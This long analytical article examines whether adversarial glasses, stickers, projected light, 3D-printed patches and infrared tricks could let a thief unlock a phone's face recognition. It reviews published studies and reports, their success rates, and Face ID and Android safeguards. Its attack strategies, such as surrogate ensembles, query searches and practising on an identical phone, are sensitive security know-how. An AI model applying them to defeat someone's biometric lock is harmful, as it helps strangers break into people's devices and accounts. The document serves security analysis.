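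The 69.70% average excludes abandoned targets. When an impersonation failed, the researchers picked another target at random and tried again, up to four targets per attack. They needed 22 targets to get 12 results. If the ten abandoned targets counted as 0%, the average would be about 38%. With a threshold, the 12 results average only about 39%, and three of them are 0%. These results don't measure a thief's chance against one particular owner, because the thief can't switch targets after failing.

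This selection probably also makes the new method look better than it is compared with the old one, since the researchers stopped at targets for which the new method worked. Still, the old method's results show that a success rate from one session is a poor guide to the rate in the next. In 2016, its six attacks succeeded in an average of 68% of photos without a threshold. Two years later, with other networks and targets and more head movement, its success rate was less than half that.

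The researchers estimated that tilting the head 12 degrees up or down roughly doubled the attack's chance of success compared with facing the camera directly, while turning it 10 degrees to the side reduced the chance by about a fifth. They advise operators to mount cameras at face level, but this doesn't help a phone's owner because a thief holding the phone can choose the camera angle.

In an online study, 353 participants mistook the generated glasses for real designs more often than they did the 2016 glasses, but how real the glasses look hardly matters when the wearer is alone with the phone.

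### Patches and stickers on stronger models

In *On adversarial patches* (2019), Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues attacked a public ArcFace model, which they call a "FaceID model" although it isn't Apple's system. Two of the researchers served as attackers and tried patterned glasses and patches for the forehead and nose. The team used shades of grey because both the printer and the camera changed colours.

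They measured similarity to the target directly, which is closer to a phone's check than a ranking of names.

| Photos of the attacker in patterned glasses | Similarity to the target | Similarity to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, used to compute the pattern | 0.648 | 0.041 |
| Digital, not used to compute it | 0.451 | 0.317 |
| Printed glasses in front of a camera | 0.363 | 0.305 |

Before the attack, similarity to the target was always below 0.30, and the printed glasses raised it only modestly. Similarity was about 0.20 lower when the researchers tried the pattern on new photos instead of the 14 it was trained on, and it fell by another 0.09 when they printed the pattern. Fitting the training photos too closely therefore weakened this attack more than poor colour reproduction did.

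The glasses made the attacker look slightly more like the target than like himself, which may be enough to change the name a system picks from a list. But with no patch on, photos of the attackers scored 0.65 to 0.70 against their own identities, and a threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.65 would accept those photos and reject the glasses' average score. The forehead patch reached a similarity of 0.391 on camera, and the nose patch didn't work outside the computer, even at a larger size. Pautov and colleagues give no impersonation rate, and their camera tests used only five photos for the glasses and three for the forehead patch.

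A year later, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, using computed sets of three small stickers worn on the face. They built a 3D model of the wearer's face to predict how each sticker would curve and reflect light. Ten student volunteers, six men and four women, tried to pass as three people from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset. A webcam 50 centimetres away recorded them for 20 seconds in moderate indoor light. For comparison, the researchers also made glasses generated by the 2018 method.

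| Face model | Stickers, digital | Stickers, on camera | Generated glasses, digital | Generated glasses, on camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 63.17% | 4.17% | 14.83% | 0% |
| CosFace | 88.67% | 29.17% | 70.83% | 0% |
| FaceNet | 94.50% | 54.17% | 25.67% | 0% |

The generated glasses failed completely on camera. Shen and colleagues had first checked that their copy of the method still worked on VGG-Face, so a faulty copy probably doesn't explain the failure. They attribute it to the small area of the frames and to the three models having been trained on much larger collections of pictures. This result is the best reason to doubt that printed glasses, which succeeded on VGG-Face, would also fool a better face model, even when the attacker knows that model's settings.

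The stickers did better, but on an easier test. Each system picked the highest-ranked name from its list, and the researchers set no minimum score, so the rates correspond to the more lenient column in the 2016 results.

The impersonation rates on camera also rest on fewer trials than the thousands of video frames suggest. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/24, which would be unlikely if the researchers had counted individual frames. They may have counted each pair of attacker and target as one success or failure, although ten volunteers and three targets would make 30 pairs, not 24. If so, the 4.17% rate for ArcFace means one of 24 pairs succeeded.

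### Projected light, screens and face paint

An attacker can avoid printing by using a projector to shine a computed pattern of light onto their own face. They can then change the pattern without making anything new. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, a feasibility study, used a projector and an ordinary webcam. Another early method alternated two projected images so quickly that people saw only a blend, while a camera could capture the images separately. Shen and colleagues, who describe this method, consider its equipment inconvenient.

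*Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the errors that projectors and cameras introduce. It reports high success rates and similarity scores that fell by only 14% on average between the digital and the physical attack. Pautov and colleagues measured a much larger loss with printed glasses.

A 14% fall in the score can still determine whether a phone unlocks. With a threshold of 0.8, a digital attack that scored 0.95 would score about 0.82 after the fall and succeed, but one that scored 0.90 would score about 0.77 and fail. The attacker therefore needs a digital score far enough above the threshold to stay above it after the fall, and the average doesn't show how often that is possible for a given pair of people.

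Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, simulate the camera's image processing during the search, so that the pattern allows for the camera's adjustments to the picture. They project the pattern as a kind of 3D mask made of light. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, object that the method needs special equipment and controlled lighting. These requirements are serious drawbacks in the street, but less so for a thief who can set up the equipment and control the lighting at home.

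In one of the larger physical experiments, Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested whether face paint could keep a system from recognizing the wearer, which is called dodging. They painted stripes or chevrons on 20 people, took 1,120 photos in five poses and at two distances, and ran the photos through ten face models.

| Test of the strongest pattern | Average recognition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pattern added to photos by an image generator | 26.2% |
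| Pattern painted on real faces | 80.2% |
| Random pattern painted on real faces | 94.9% |
| No paint | 99.5% |

The simulation suggested that the pattern would defeat most of the models most of the time, but on real skin the models still recognised about four faces in five. The researchers took their photos in good, consistent light that made recognition easy, which may explain part of the difference. They call the gap between digital and physical tests the main obstacle to such attacks. The gap is still wide ten years after the first printed glasses, even for the easier task of dodging.

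Several participants said that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore the paint, which is no help to a thief.

Two other recent tests also concern dodging. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems (2025)* tested a forehead patch on 10 people and found that nearly all its effect came from the strip just above the eyebrows. Pautov and colleagues had also found that forehead patches worked better close to the eyebrows. In *From Pixels to Reality (2026)*, a real face recognition camera failed to verify five volunteers who held a phone displaying the pattern near the lower part of the face. A screen shows brighter colours than paper and can change pattern instantly, so it could also make impersonation more convenient, but the demonstration didn't attempt that.

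### In front of a phone

Most of this research does not test a phone's own face unlock. Among the papers they collected, Wang and colleagues cite 26 for laboratory tests, in which researchers photographed people and ran the pictures through a face model, and only four for tests of complete systems such as phones and payment apps. The laboratory results can still show which conditions on a phone would help an attacker.

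Distance matters less than one might expect. Shen and colleagues repeated their test at 30 centimetres, which they chose to represent unlocking a phone or laptop. The stickers' success rate on FaceNet was 45.83% at that distance, 54.17% at 50 centimetres and 33.33% at 70. The rate on CosFace was the same at all three distances, and on ArcFace it stayed below 10%. A closer camera records finer detail, but these models discard much of it by shrinking every face to between 96 and 160 pixels across. A phone's short range mainly means that the attacker doesn't have to design for many distances.

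Controlling the light helps more. On FaceNet, the success rate was 29.17% in dim light, 54.17% in moderate light and 41.71% in bright light. A thief at home can choose the light level that suits the pattern and take the photos for the search in the same light. This control helps even more with a projector, because the thief can darken the room, although a phone with an ordinary camera then has less light to capture the rest of the face.

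A phone's camera usually captures the user from the front, which suits patterns computed for that view, and a thief can hold still. But the stickers may work best at an angle the device doesn't accept. On ArcFace, their success rate rose from 4.17% to 29.17% when the volunteers turned their heads 20 degrees so that the stickers faced the camera, and fell to zero when they turned the other way. According to Microsoft, Windows Hello on Windows 10 ignores a face turned more than 15 degrees.

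An attacker working in private can also use a larger pattern. In Shen and colleagues' digital tests on ArcFace, making each sticker a quarter wider and taller raised the success rate from 16.89% to 56.67%. On a real face, the eyes and the shape of the nose limit how large the stickers can be. They also kept the stickers small because a liveness check may mistake a covered face for a mask.

The iPhone's limit of five failed attempts works strongly against the attacker. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers printed and tried pairs of glasses until one worked, and they had dozens of video frames in which to succeed. Depth and infrared sensors add obstacles that these visible-light tests didn't include. Other researchers have tried to overcome those obstacles with 3D-printed patches and infrared light.

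The researchers who wore the glasses and stickers had the settings of the face model they were trying to fool. Their success rates account for the losses from printing and the camera, but not for the further drop a thief would face by computing the pattern on a different model.

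## Whether an attack opens a phone whose model the attacker has never seen

An attacker who doesn't know the settings of a phone's face model can compute a pattern on a surrogate model, or query the phone by showing it one pattern after another, using each result to improve the next. Researchers have fooled commercial face recognition with both methods, but a locked phone gives an attacker much less help than those systems did.

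### Computing the pattern on other models

Face models from different teams all learn to tell people apart, so they may respond to some of the same features. An adversarial pattern can fool a model the attacker has never used if it exploits one of these shared features, but it will probably fail if it exploits something specific to the model it was built on. An attacker who has only that one model to test on can't tell which of the two the pattern exploits.

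Using several surrogates at once reduces this problem. For impersonation, the attacker would look for the change r that makes the average similarity

average(r) = (1/N) × Σ similarity(Fᵢ(x + r), tᵢ)

as large as possible. Here Fᵢ is one of N surrogate models, and tᵢ is the embedding that this model computes from a photo of the owner. Each model needs its own tᵢ, because two models describe the same face with unrelated lists of numbers.

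Suppose one pattern scores 0.95, 0.35 and 0.32 on three surrogates, while another scores 0.80, 0.76 and 0.78. An attacker with only the first surrogate would print the first pattern. An attacker with all three would print the second, because its average is 0.78 and the first pattern's is 0.54. A pattern that works on three models has a better chance of working on a fourth, but it may still fail.

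*From Pixels to Reality* applies this idea to dodging. Its attack, DiPA, computes a patch for a phone screen by minimizing the sum of the similarity scores from three public models, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace. ArcFace and CosFace are similar, so these surrogates may offer less variety than three dissimilar models would.

Restricting the search can also help an attack work on a model the attacker has never seen. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* introduces GaP, a forehead patch for dodging. The search adds soft grey blobs to a blank patch, mirrors one half onto the other, and keeps the blobs that most reduce the similarity score ArcFace returns. The researchers then tried the patch on FaceNet, which the search had not used. They also tested less restricted patches and two simple ones that needed no search.

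| Patch added to stored photos | Dodging success on ArcFace | Dodging success on FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Piece of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Computed, symmetrical, in colour | 70.1% | 58.2% |
| Computed, grey, not symmetrical | 65.4% | 68.5% |
| Computed, grey and symmetrical (GaP) | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Allowing colour lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points on ArcFace and 28 on FaceNet. With colour allowed, the search apparently found details that affect ArcFace but matter little to FaceNet. But the patches without colour also did better on ArcFace itself, so part of their advantage may be that a search with a limited number of tries can cover a small range of patterns more thoroughly than a large one.

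The piece of another person's forehead, which took no computation to design, defeated FaceNet about four-fifths as often as GaP did. FaceNet seems easily confused when the forehead is covered, which would explain why GaP worked better on FaceNet than on the model it was designed for. When ten people wore the printed GaP patch on camera, FaceNet misidentified them in 92% to 99% of video frames and ArcFace in 63% to 72%. The camera test didn't include the simple patches, so it can't show how much of this effect came from the calculation.

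### Why dodging results don't show that a phone will open

GaP and DiPA only prevent a system from recognising the wearer. This is called dodging, and it transfers to unfamiliar models more easily than impersonation because the embedding can end up anywhere outside the region the system accepts as a match. To impersonate the phone's owner, a thief has to move the embedding into that region, which at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 extends only about 37 degrees from the owner's template. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the template, with a similarity near zero. A pattern that merely shifts the embedding unpredictably on an unfamiliar model may therefore hide the wearer, but it will hardly ever make the phone accept them as its owner.

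Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++, a commercial service, by adding patterns to stored pictures. Randomly coloured glasses dodged recognition straight away in several images, but impersonation required a search.

DiPA provides some of the better evidence of transfer to a commercial device, but again only for dodging. Five volunteers each tried five patches, five times per patch, in front of a commercial face recognition camera. The camera failed to identify them in 48% of trials, and in 56% with a version whose colours change more smoothly. Three earlier attacks succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. The smoother version is also more restricted, so its advantage fits the GaP results. However, the difference is only ten trials out of 125.

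DiPA's effect on other systems varied greatly. It lowered the similarity score to between 0.15 and 0.17 on MobileFaceNet, a network designed for mobile devices, but only to between 0.76 and 0.78 on Face++. The two systems may not score on the same scale, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a large effect on a published model is weak evidence that an attack will greatly affect a commercial one.

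In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues listed strong transfer to commercial and confidential systems as an unsolved challenge for physical attacks. They noted that research on attacks lags behind face recognition and focuses on classic models, which may have little in common with the one in a phone.

### Improving the pattern from the system's answers

Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++ by querying it. They considered a surrogate too demanding because they assumed an attacker would need the target's training data and enough computing power to train a good imitation. Face++ let customers upload pictures of people and train a recognition system in the cloud. The researchers trained one to recognise the same ten people as their smallest network. For each picture they submitted, it returned the three most likely names and a confidence score for each.

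Their method, particle swarm optimisation, started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, drawn onto a picture of the attacker. In each round, every pair's colours moved towards the best version of that pair so far and towards the best pair in the whole group, with some randomness. The researchers judged each pair by

objective = rank of target × (top score / target's score)

and looked for the smallest value. Suppose that the target comes third with a score of 20 and the leading name scores 60. The objective is 3 × 60/20 = 9. If new colours lift the target to second place, with 40 against 50, it falls to 2 × 50/40 = 2.5. It reaches 1 when the target comes first. The search can therefore detect progress long before the impersonation succeeds.

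If the target wasn't among the three names, the researchers set the objective to 50. All such pairs of glasses therefore got the same score, so the scores couldn't guide the search. To get around this, the researchers first impersonated someone else, usually the person in second place, hoping the target would appear among the top three along the way.

The experiment used four pairs of people. Two pairs were chosen at random, and two were chosen to be difficult because the target wasn't among the top three names for the original picture. The attack was run three times on each pair and succeeded all twelve times.

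| Person in the picture | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Researcher A | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Researcher B | 134 |
| A fourth person from the laboratory | Researcher C | 25 |
| The same fourth person | Clive Owen | 59 |

The attack that needed only 25 queries probably succeeded with one of the 25 random starting pairs of glasses, before the search had changed anything. This suggests the system, which matched faces to only ten names and required no minimum score, was easy to confuse. Sharif and colleagues made the changes digitally and never printed these glasses.

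The search would get much less information from a phone. A phone checks only for its owner's face, so the attacker can't impersonate somebody else as an intermediate step. And because a phone shows no score, every failed pattern would count as a 50 in the Face++ search, and the attacker would have to guess until one worked.

The scores a thief would need exist briefly inside the phone. For its two higher security classes, the Android Open Source Project forbids makers to let unencrypted embeddings leave the protected environment, because anyone with an embedding could calculate a score. The lowest class is exempt from this rule, so its software may be easier to spy on, but a thief would first have to break into the locked phone's software.

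A search that changes many details can require many queries. GaP sent about 10,000 to ArcFace, each of which returned a similarity score. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* also lists the rate limits of commercial services. At the 20 queries a minute of Microsoft's free service, 10,000 queries would take a little over eight hours, and at the default paid rate of 10 a second, about 17 minutes. These limits mostly slow an attacker down, but a phone soon stops accepting faces at all.

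### How many attempts a phone allows

Apple allows at most five failed matches, and an iPhone may offer passcode entry sooner. The Android Open Source Project's rules for Android 17 depend on the phone's security class.

| Face unlock | Failed attempts before the phone requires a PIN or passcode |
|---|---|
| Face ID | 5 |
| Android, lowest and middle classes | 3 |
| Android, highest class | At most 20 |

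On phones in the lower two classes, a biometric from the highest class, such as a good fingerprint sensor, can replace the PIN after three failures, but that doesn't help a thief. Google recommends, but doesn't require, a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failures. A failure counts toward the limit only if the camera captured a face of adequate quality.

It seems odd that the highest class allows the most attempts. Google may accept this because phones in that class have to resist fakes better. Their spoof acceptance rate can be at most 7%, compared with 30% in the lowest class. If attempts were independent and a fake succeeded exactly that often, three attempts on a phone in the lowest class would succeed with a chance of

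1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

and twenty attempts on a phone in the highest class with a chance of

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The stricter phone would do slightly worse. However, makers can set a limit lower than 20, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent.

The limits on failed attempts restrict a thief more than a flatmate. On Android, the count resets when the owner enters the PIN, which phones in the lower two classes must ask for at least once every 24 hours, so someone with regular access to the phone gets new attempts. A thief would have to guess the PIN to get more, which isn't easy. According to Android Authority, Android 17 allows 20 wrong guesses on supported devices, down from as many as 1,800 over five years.

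### What repeated attempts are worth

Two of the six impersonations with printed glasses in 2016 worked in about 16% of photos when ranking first was enough. If a phone accepted a pair of glasses in 16% of attempts, and each attempt were independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

or 58%. With three attempts it would be 41%, and with twenty it would be 97%.

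Repeated attempts may not improve a thief's chances, because the thief brings the same glasses and the same face to each one. Only the pose, the light and the camera's noise change. An average success rate of 16% could mean that every pair of glasses works in 16% of attempts, in which case five attempts would raise the chance to 58%. It could also mean that 16% of glasses always work and the rest never do, in which case the chance would stay at 16%.

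The 2016 results with a threshold fall between these extremes. If every attempt had the six attacks' average success rate of 54%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 98%. Calculating that chance for each attack and then averaging gives only 66%, because more attempts don't help the two attacks that never worked. Even 66% is probably too high, since it treats photos from one session as independent.

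Those two failures were the same attacks that had ranked first in 16% of photos. No number of attempts helps when the chance of success is zero, because

1 − (1 − 0)⁵ = 0

Most attempts weren't close to succeeding, though a few dozen photos can't prove that the chance was zero. The network gave the targets average probabilities of 0.33 and 0.08, while a match required more than 0.85 and 0.90, respectively. A thief in this position would need a better pattern, since five more attempts with the old one would be of little use.

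The thief could instead bring five patterns, each computed on different surrogate models. The attempts would then be less alike, but all five would still depend on the same pictures of the owner and the same wearer.

### Practising on another phone

A thief can practise on their own phone of the same model. If it runs the same software, it should contain the same face recognition model. Because the thief knows its passcode, the limit on attempts only slows them down. The highest average in the Face++ experiment was 134 queries, which would require entering the passcode about 26 times at five attempts per entry.

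The practice phone doesn't show a score either, so an attacker can't easily use it to improve a pattern gradually, but can use it to choose among finished ones. If each pattern computed on surrogates has a 5% chance of fooling the phone's model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 23% with five patterns and 95% with sixty. The attacker could find the one that works by testing them all on the practice phone. Practice can therefore make up for a low transfer rate if the practice phone holds a good copy of the owner's template.

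Getting that copy is difficult. The obvious method is to enrol a photo of the owner, but this works only if the phone accepts a photo during enrolment. A phone that does may well accept one at unlocking too, in which case the thief doesn't need a pattern. The method is most useful on a phone that checks for fakes less strictly during enrolment than at unlocking. A maker might allow that because the person enrolling has already entered the PIN.

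Even if enrolment succeeds, the template comes from a picture, while the owner's template comes from a live face, so a pattern that barely matches the first may not match the second. The thief could instead enrol a willing friend and try to impersonate them, which would show whether the method can fool this phone's model at all. But the 2016 results varied so much between pairs of people that success against a friend would be weak evidence that the attack would work against the owner.

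The attacker would also have to do most of the practice before stealing the phone, because even phones in Android's highest class require the PIN at least every 72 hours.

### The glasses that reportedly opened 19 phones

RealAI's demonstration in January 2021 is evidence that a pattern can open phones whose face models the attacker hasn't seen. According to Kang, the team used an algorithm to turn a photo of the target into a pattern for the area around the eyes. A tester printed the pattern, attached it to a pair of glasses and looked into each of 19 Android phones. They came from five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap phones to flagships, including one released the month before. Kang reports that the team opened all 19 within 15 minutes but couldn't open an iPhone 11. The team also passed face checks in government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the owner's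 name.

BestHub's summary of the demonstration, *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, adds that the team enrolled the same face on all 20 phones. It calls the iPhone a control, but the iPhone result can't show whether the pattern mattered. A useful control would have the same tester try to unlock the Android phones with no glasses, with plain glasses, and with glasses in a different pattern. Neither Kang nor BestHub mentions such a test.

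The two accounts also leave out how many attempts each phone took, how many failed, and how many people wore the glasses. If the 15 minutes cover all 19 phones, the tester spent an average of about 47 seconds on each, enough for only a few attempts. If 15 minutes was the limit for a single phone, the tester may have needed many attempts and entered the PIN between them. Apart from the iPhone 11, neither account names a phone or a software version, so nobody could repeat the test from these descriptions. Both also omit which surrogate models the team used and whether the team had practised on the same phones.

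It is unclear what pattern the researchers put on the glasses. BestHub's first summary describes a computed pattern based on the victim's eyes. According to BestHub's *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes*, the researchers printed the target's face, especially the eye region, and placed it on the glasses. Both accounts are second-hand and may simplify the method, and neither establishes whether a plain print of the owner's eyes would have worked as well.

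The result is weaker than the number of phones makes it look. If one wearer impersonated the same enrolled face on all 19 phones, the demonstration tested only one pair of people. That pair may have been an easy one, like the two pairs that succeeded in every photo in 2016. Several phones from one brand may also share a face model.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory tests. Shen and colleagues' generated glasses never worked on camera against ArcFace, CosFace or FaceNet, even though the researchers had those models' settings. RealAI may have had a much better method, or the phones may have had weaker models or looser thresholds than the laboratory systems. The glasses may also have worked partly as a picture of the owner. The demonstration is good reason to distrust the face unlock on many Android phones of that period, but it is much weaker evidence that computed patterns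 transfer to phones, because the published accounts don't separate the pattern's effect from these other explanations.

An Android phone's security class doesn't show whether an adversarial pattern would unlock it, because a phone could reach the highest class without anyone having tried patterned glasses on it. The test procedure in the Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* uses printed photos, photos and videos on screens, and 3D-printed masks. It mainly measures resistance to copies of the owner's face and doesn't cover other patterns. Google acknowledges that such patterns might one day fool even phones with depth sensors, and says it would then revise the procedure.

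## Whether depth, infrared and liveness checks stop the attack

Most of the printed glasses and stickers only had to fool models that use colour pictures. Some phones also measure the shape of the face and record how it reflects infrared light. Face ID does both, and Apple has published an outline of its design. Coloured ink gives an attacker little control over shape or infrared reflection.

### How Face ID checks a face

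After the attention check, an iPhone projects its infrared dots and captures a sequence of depth maps and infrared images. Apple says the phone digitally signs this data and sends it to the Secure Enclave for matching, while the separate anti-spoofing network guards against photos and masks. Apple doesn't mention ordinary colour pictures in describing this process.

The phone captures the images and depth maps in a random order, and each device projects its own random pattern of dots. A recording made on one iPhone would therefore have the wrong order and dot pattern for another. The digital signature should also expose false images that bypass the camera.

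Apple gives the same odds, less than 1 in 1,000,000, that a random stranger could unlock the device when Face ID is set up to work with a face mask. In this mode, the camera needs to see only the owner's eyes, and the attention check always applies. Deliberate impersonation may be easier because less of the face has to match, but the odds for random strangers don't measure that.

The dots reveal depth because the projector and the camera look at the face from slightly different positions. A nearby finger seems to jump sideways when you close one eye and then the other, and a dot on a near surface likewise appears further to one side than a dot on a distant one. In the simplest arrangement,

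distance = f × b / shift

where b is the gap between projector and camera, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, and the shift is how far the dot has moved from where it would appear on a very distant surface. Suppose that f is 600 pixels and b is 25 millimetres (invented figures, since Apple's guides don't give the real ones). A dot on a cheek 300 millimetres away shifts by 50 pixels, and a dot on the tip of a nose 20 millimetres closer shifts by about 53.6. If someone holds up a flat photo at 300 millimetres, every dot shifts by about 50 pixels, including those on the nose.

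### What a flat pattern looks like to these sensors

If a thief wears patterned glasses, the depth map shows a real face, but it is the thief's, and the colours on the frames don't change its shape. A flat patch across the nose also flattens relief that should appear in the depth map. Yang and colleagues compared images of a flat patch and a shaped one, and only the flat one stood out in depth and infrared.

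Infrared cameras can also disrupt an attack, because a pattern computed for a colour camera can fade or change in an infrared image. Red and green inks, for example, may reflect infrared light almost equally. However, an attacker can compute a pattern for infrared instead, and can give a patch the shape of a face.

### A patch shaped like part of a face

Yang and colleagues did the second of these in 2023 with a 3D-printed patch they call AT3D. They represented its surface as a mesh of small triangles. The mesh for the eyes and nose had 35,709 corner points, each with three numbers for position and three for colour, or about 214,000 numbers in all. Adjusting these points directly produced rough surfaces that sometimes cut through themselves, and patches that transferred less well to other models.

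Their solution was to search within a statistical model of faces, which builds each face from an average and a set of standard variations:

shape = average shape + B₁α + B₂β

colour = average colour + B₃τ

The tables B₁, B₂ and B₃ hold the variations, and α, β and τ set how much of each to add. The search adjusts only 224 numbers: 80 for the shape that distinguishes one person from another, 64 for expression and 80 for colour. Most settings near the average still produce something that looks like a face.

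For impersonation, the search looks for the values of α, β and τ that make

similarity(F(x*), F(v))

as large as possible. F is the surrogate model, v is a photo of the victim, and x* is a photo of the attacker with the patch drawn onto it. At each of 300 steps, software redraws the patch to fit the attacker's pose and uses the gradient to improve the numbers. The objective doesn't include an anti-spoofing check. Yang and colleagues relied on the patch's realistic shape and colour to get past one.

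They first compared different kinds of patch digitally, on 400 pairs of pictures. These results are for patches over the eyes and nose, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

| Patch added to stored pictures | Success on ArcFace | Success on a commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 10.75% |
| Flat, computed to tolerate small transformations | 99.50% | 36.25% |
| Shaped, every point adjusted | 96.75% | 75.00% |
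| Shaped, 224 numbers adjusted | 100% | 87.00% |

All four patches did well on the surrogate, but the shaped ones transferred far better, partly because they started as a likeness of the victim. In another test, with a different surrogate, the success rate on the commercial service was 84.75% when the search began with the victim's features and 41.50% when it began with the attacker's. Yang and colleagues suggest that starting with the victim's features helps the search avoid poor solutions. They don't report a result for the victim's features without the search, which would have shown how much the search added.

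### What the patch opened

For the physical tests, the researchers made patches for 50 attacker-victim pairs and stuck them to the attackers' faces. They tried the patches on commercial recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, on four anti-spoofing services, and on four devices that check both identity and liveness.

| Test of the printed patch | Result |
|---|---|
| Three recognition services | Average similarity to the victim rose from between 8.5% and 24.1% to between 74.9% and 84.2% |
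| Four anti-spoofing services | 46, 48, 41 and 48 of 50 wearers passed |
| Device S-1 | 23 of 50 wearers accepted |
| Device S-2 | 6 of 10 |
| Device S-3 | 7 of 10 |
| Device S-4 | 3 of 10 |

The averages for the recognition services show a large effect, but they don't show how many of the 50 pairs would have passed a particular threshold. One of the anti-spoofing services, FaceID from Face++, is unrelated to Apple's Face ID.

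The researchers uploaded images to the anti-spoofing services, so a high pass rate there doesn't mean that the patch would fool a depth sensor. They also chose services that don't ask the person to do anything, while some other liveness checks ask for a specified action. A wearer could turn their head on request, but a patch around the eyes might make blinking difficult. Some of the same researchers had earlier used a 3D patch to pass a commercial liveness service, in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022).

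The device results are better evidence, because the same patch had to match the victim and pass for part of a real face. Two of the devices were phones with colour and depth cameras. The other two were access control systems, such as those at building entrances, with colour, depth and infrared cameras. Yang and colleagues didn't say which of S-1 to S-4 were the phones.

S-1 was probably an access control system, since the researchers could load many victims into it at once and read its similarity scores, which phones don't normally allow. If so, the two phones are among the other three devices, and together they accepted 9 to 13 of 20 wearers. That is a high success rate for phones with depth cameras, but it comes from only ten pairs per phone, and the researchers don't say how many attempts each pair made.

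They also write that they imported each victim's information into the devices, but don't explain whether the victims enrolled by looking into the phones themselves. A phone that accepted a photo at enrolment would have no accurate record of the depth of the victim's face, and would be easier to fool with the patch.

Nothing in the study shows that either phone was an iPhone. Yang and colleagues list infrared cameras for the access control systems but not for the phones, and Face ID needs an infrared image. Their results are strong evidence that a depth camera doesn't make a phone safe from a shaped patch, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the patch is to fool Face ID.

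### Glasses made for an infrared camera

An office printer can produce patterns that show up on an infrared camera. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif used patterned glasses, like those that Sharif had worked on in 2016, to test whether face recognition in near-infrared light is harder to attack, as it might seem to be because the images vary less with the lighting and have one channel instead of three. They printed a range of greys and photographed them with an infrared camera. On a scale from 0 to 255, the greys came out between about 40 and 180, nearly in proportion to the printed values. The search for an adversarial pattern therefore only has to stay within that range.

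Three people wore the glasses in a dark room lit by infrared lamps. The researchers took ten pictures for each attack and ran them through six research models. Five of the models came from the LightCNN family, and one of those five had extra training to resist attacks.

| Model used to compute the pattern | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| The target model (average of all six) | 98.33% | 77.77% |
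| The target model, with extra training to resist attacks | 96.66% | 36.66% |
| Another model in the LightCNN family | 23.33% to 63.33% | 0% to 36.66% |
| A model outside the target's family | 0% to 33.33% | 0% |

Infrared recognition evidently has the same basic weakness as colour recognition. However, impersonation never succeeded on a model from another family, and this result, in the last row of the table, matters most for a thief. Cohen and Sharif hadn't tried to make the attack transfer better between models, and they expect that known techniques would help. Their models also picked the most similar person from a list, without requiring a minimum score, and used no depth information. They mention Face ID and Windows Hello as examples of infrared recognition in use but tested neither.

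### Infrared light that fools ordinary cameras

Two other attacks use infrared light but target face recognition models that use colour pictures. An ordinary camera's sensor picks up some light that people can't see, so the attacks can leave coloured spots or blur in the picture without anyone nearby seeing anything unusual.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, fitted small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap. One attacker they imagine is a student who wants to unlock an unattended laptop in a library. They attacked FaceNet with full knowledge of the model. Their dodging attack worked every time, but only because the lamps lit the face so brightly that the software couldn't detect it. On a phone, that would only stop the attacker from unlocking it.

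Their figure of over 70% for impersonation comes from a study of stored pictures. It is the share of cases in which the search found a pattern that the lamps should be able to produce. The physical test was much smaller. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* that it involved one attacker and four successful targets. Adjusting the lamps took about five minutes for each impersonation, according to a summary on a computing blog, *Invisible mask* (2019).

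*Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) points out that a filter that blocks infrared light easily stops this attack. An infrared camera can't use such a filter because it needs infrared light to capture the face. Extra lamps could therefore put bright spots on an infrared image, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether such spots could make an infrared system mistake one person for another.

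Wang and colleagues built an infrared laser into a pair of glasses and pointed it into a colour camera. A weak beam blurs the image, a stronger one can hide the wearer's identity, and a very strong one stops the software from finding a face. Impersonating a chosen person was much harder. In a preliminary test, 15 people each tried 190 laser settings against five targets. Out of 2,850 combinations for each target, the numbers of successes were 0, 22, 17, 6 and 0.

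They then used a simulation to predict which attackers and settings would work, and reported success rates of up to about 80% within seconds. A group could choose its most suitable member as the attacker, but a lone thief could use only their own face. The attack also adds light to a colour picture, while Face ID compares infrared images and depth maps, so the results don't apply to an iPhone.

### Light that falsifies the depth map

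An attacker could also try to make a depth sensor measure distance incorrectly. In the earlier example, a dot on the cheek shifted by 50 pixels. If stray light made the system measure that shift as 53.6 pixels, the cheek would seem 20 millimetres closer than it was. Enough of these errors in the right places could make the thief's face appear to have the owner's shape.

Li and colleagues attacked face recognition based on structured light, which measures shape with a projected pattern. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that their method can cause both dodging and impersonation, and that it worked both on models that take 3D point clouds and on models that take depth images. The attacks targeted face models in a study, not named products.

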